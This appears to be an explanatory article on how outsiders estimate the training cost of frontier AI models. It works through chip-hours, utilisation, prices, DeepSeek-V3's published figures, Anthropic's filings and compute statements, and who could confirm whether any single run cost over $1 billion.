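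Chips were also scarce. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, while also needing chips to serve users and run experiments. The experiments reduce the risk of a large run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has explained that a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to one.

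These pressures may be temporary. Post-training was cheap to expand because it started from a small base, and Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that its growth could not last much more than another year. The first pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP, which You expected in 2027, would cost about $1.4 billion if H100s rented for $2 an hour, though newer chips could make it cheaper.

Reinforcement learning and smaller models also make it harder to say what a single model costs. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the computation used to train the larger one. If it should, a model with a cheap final training run could have cost far more than $1 billion to produce.

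## What outsiders can and cannot check

The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 depend on numbers that OpenAI and xAI have not published. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the full paper behind the GPT-4 estimate, measured how much such gaps affect cost estimates. It assigned each input a range of plausible values and calculated costs for thousands of random combinations. The 90% interval for amortised cost plus energy ran from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on Google's TPUs.

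The central estimate of GPT-4's training cost is $40 million, with an interval of $12 million to $160 million, far below $1 billion. But for any GPU-trained model with a central estimate above $250 million, the interval includes $1 billion. The cost of acquiring the chips is more certain because an analyst doesn't need to know how long they ran. For GPUs, that interval is 0.5 to 2 times the central estimate.

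### Chips, time, utilisation and price

A 10% error in the number of chips, the length of the run or the price changes a cloud-price estimate by 10%. The table shows how the estimate changes when one input varies across Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 and the other two stay at their midpoints.

| Input | Range | Cloud-price cost of GPT-4.5's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000–100,000 | $250–620 million |
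| Length of the run | 90–165 days | $290–530 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50–3.00 | $280–555 million |

No single input or pair of inputs brings the cost to $1 billion. The most expensive pair, 100,000 chips at $3 an hour, gives about $880 million.

Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images and its power capacity, but these don't show how many of its chips were used for a single training run. Estimates for a whole company can be just as uncertain. Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

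Developers also seldom say when a run began. Where Cottier and colleagues lacked a training time, they used the median of the known cases, about 33 days, and they usually assumed that training ended 60 days before publication. That assumption can be off by months, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release. Wrong dates alone have little effect on the estimates. When the researchers shifted the dates on which developers bought their chips and started training, average costs changed by between −4% and +10%. A wrong duration causes a larger error, because a run of 66 days uses twice the chip-hours of a run of 33 days on the same cluster.

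Utilisation matters only when an analyst estimates the cost from a total in FLOP, and then the number format matters too. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At the same utilisation, a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers needs half the chip-hours for the same FLOP. If the developer publishes a FLOP total without the format, an analyst's cost estimate can therefore be off by a factor of two.

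The price of computing capacity is usually in a private contract. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent virtually all of theirs from cloud partners at negotiated prices. For developers that own their chips, Cottier and colleagues considered their estimates of chip prices accurate only to within a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs. The depreciation rate affects the cost estimate much less than the price does. Lowering the rate from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year cut estimated costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 added 10%. Even an extreme rate of 0.3 added only 30%. With faster depreciation, a run uses up a larger share of each chip's value, but chips bought earlier are worth less when the run starts, so the two effects partly cancel.

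The paper's two comparisons with reported costs, for OPT-175B and BLOOM, tested only its assumptions about prices and depreciation, because the chip-hours came from the developers' own published figures. BLOOM's developers, for example, reported 1,161,261 hours on A100 chips at 48% utilisation. When a company doesn't publish its hardware use, an analyst has to estimate the chip-hours as well, and those estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three, according to the paper.

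### Where one model's training ends

Even with better data on hardware, outsiders would not know how much of its cost to assign to one model. Developers often release several models from the same base, the network produced by pre-training, and refine each one differently. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before refinement. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These results would be expected if all three shared a base and differed mainly in reinforcement learning, but similar losses don't prove that they did. An outside analyst made a similar guess about the later Claude Opus 4.0 and Opus 4.8 in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*.

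Suppose a company spends $600 million on a base model and then $250 million on reinforcement learning for each of three releases. If the full cost of the base model is counted toward every release, each one costs $850 million. If that cost is split equally, each costs $450 million. If the three releases are counted as one model, it costs $1.35 billion, the only one of these figures above the State of AI Report's $1 billion threshold.

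### A sum that readers can redo

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published nearly everything needed to work out the cost of one final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The company assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

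Readers can substitute another price. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. The report also gives the cluster size, 2,048 chips, so all the work would take about 57 days if every chip ran continuously.

DeepSeek supplied the chip-hour figure itself, but its report gives enough detail to check whether the figure is plausible. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing that in 2.664 million chip-hours requires about 35% of an H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or 17% of its peak with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic, and both rates are believable.

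DeepSeek wrote that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The $5.576 million is therefore the cost of the final run at cloud prices, and is a poor guide to development cost. It is also far less than the cost of acquiring the chips. At Epoch AI's price of about $60,000 for an installed H100, 2,048 chips would cost $123 million.

### Company accounts

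Accounts give totals for a whole company. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2023 total shows that Anthropic did not pay $1 billion for the computing behind any run that year. Anthropic could still have used a cluster worth more than $1 billion, because the cloud provider would have paid for it.

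A large spending total doesn't establish that any single training run cost over $1 billion. Anthropic filed a registration statement, called an S-1, before selling shares to the public in 2026. It shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The article gives this expense as one sum, without separating training models from serving users or listing the cost of any model.

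Epoch AI drew on reporting by The Information for a rough division of Anthropic's 2025 spending between training models and serving users. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training. The Information also reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving users cost about $2.7 billion. The revenue figure comes from company projections made in December 2025.

If Anthropic divided its spending the same way in the third quarter of 2026, about $6 billion went to training and research. Final runs took about 10% to 23% of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The same share at Anthropic would be $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion, divided among however many models it trained. The true amount may be lower, because Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier and serving users has probably taken a growing share of its spending.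 Outsiders can't tell whether one run cost $1 billion, even with a filing this detailed.

Reported totals for the same company can also be hard to reconcile. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $1.5 billion on servers for training in 2024. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* compares this with a $1.35 billion bill from Amazon's cloud business and argues that the company's real computing costs were much higher. Both figures could be correct, since the first covers only training and the second only what Amazon charged.

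### Anthropic's correction

Developers occasionally tell outsiders that their estimates are wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

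Kaplan gave no dollar figure. Epoch AI has assumed 15–35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for H100-class chips. On those assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes 80 million to 187 million chip-hours and costs about $120 million to $560 million. Most of the 2026 Claude models would then cost well under $1 billion at cloud prices.

Reinforcement learning could raise the cost. The model has to generate long answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and utilisation can fall to around 5%. In the extreme case where all 10^26 FLOP ran at 5%, the cost would be about $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion. If half the operations ran at 5% and half at 35%, it would be $480 million to $960 million, which is under the $1 billion threshold.

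The conversion is only a guide, because Anthropic also trains on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, whose prices and speeds differ from an H100's. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. Nesov considered a total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, which would cost $360 million to $1.7 billion on the same assumptions.

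After a correction from someone with access to the real number, Nesov's reply halved an earlier outside estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing to about 25,000. To make the new figure fit what was known about Anthropic's profit margins, Nesov had to change assumptions about the number format, the amount of training data and how efficiently the chips ran, all of which had looked reasonable before the correction.

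Anthropic's Kaplan used this number to argue that a model's training computation is a poor guide to its abilities. A developer might also want to understate its computation, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models that carry safety obligations. But Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. A lower threshold would bring more models under the law, which makes a self-serving understatement less likely.

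### Why companies keep the figures private

OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left the hardware and training computation out of its GPT-4 report. Disclosure could help competitors because a rival that knows both a model's abilities and the computation behind it can work out how efficient the developer's methods are, and whether they are worth trying to copy. The price per chip-hour is also sensitive, because publishing it would weaken the cloud provider's position with other customers and could reveal the developer's profit margins.

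Any cost per model would also depend on how the company divided shared spending among its releases, and the company has little reason to publish a figure that critics could dispute.

### Who could confirm a cost

Cloud providers hold some of the best evidence because they know how many chips a customer reserved, for how long and at what price. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which became public through press reports, show $34 billion in costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Microsoft's invoices could therefore confirm much of what OpenAI spent. But a provider may not know which jobs were experiments and which belonged to a final run, and it would need its customer's permission to publish the records.

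Auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair as a whole, and those accounts don't have to list each model's cost separately. A company could hire an auditor to match one training run's job records against the invoices, but it isn't required to. Filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't mean a regulator has verified the costs either. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

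Governments could learn about large runs through notification rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computation to identify models that deserve scrutiny, with notification as one possible requirement. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a run that costs $1 billion at cloud prices uses at least 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a rule set at 10^26 would normally cover it. However, a run dominated by reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation could cost that much and fall below the threshold. The regulator would also be told only the amount of computation, and would still need the chip-hours and the price to calculate the cost.

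Evaluators working inside the laboratories are better placed to check a run's cost. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes reporting how it allocates its computing. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor such measurements. With job records and invoices, those evaluators could check a run's chip-hours and price directly. But their task is to assess safety, so someone would have to ask them for a cost and specify how to measure it. To check the 2023 forecast, they would also need to examine runs that took place before October 2024, and the most important records, those for GPT-4.5, belong to OpenAI and Microsoft.
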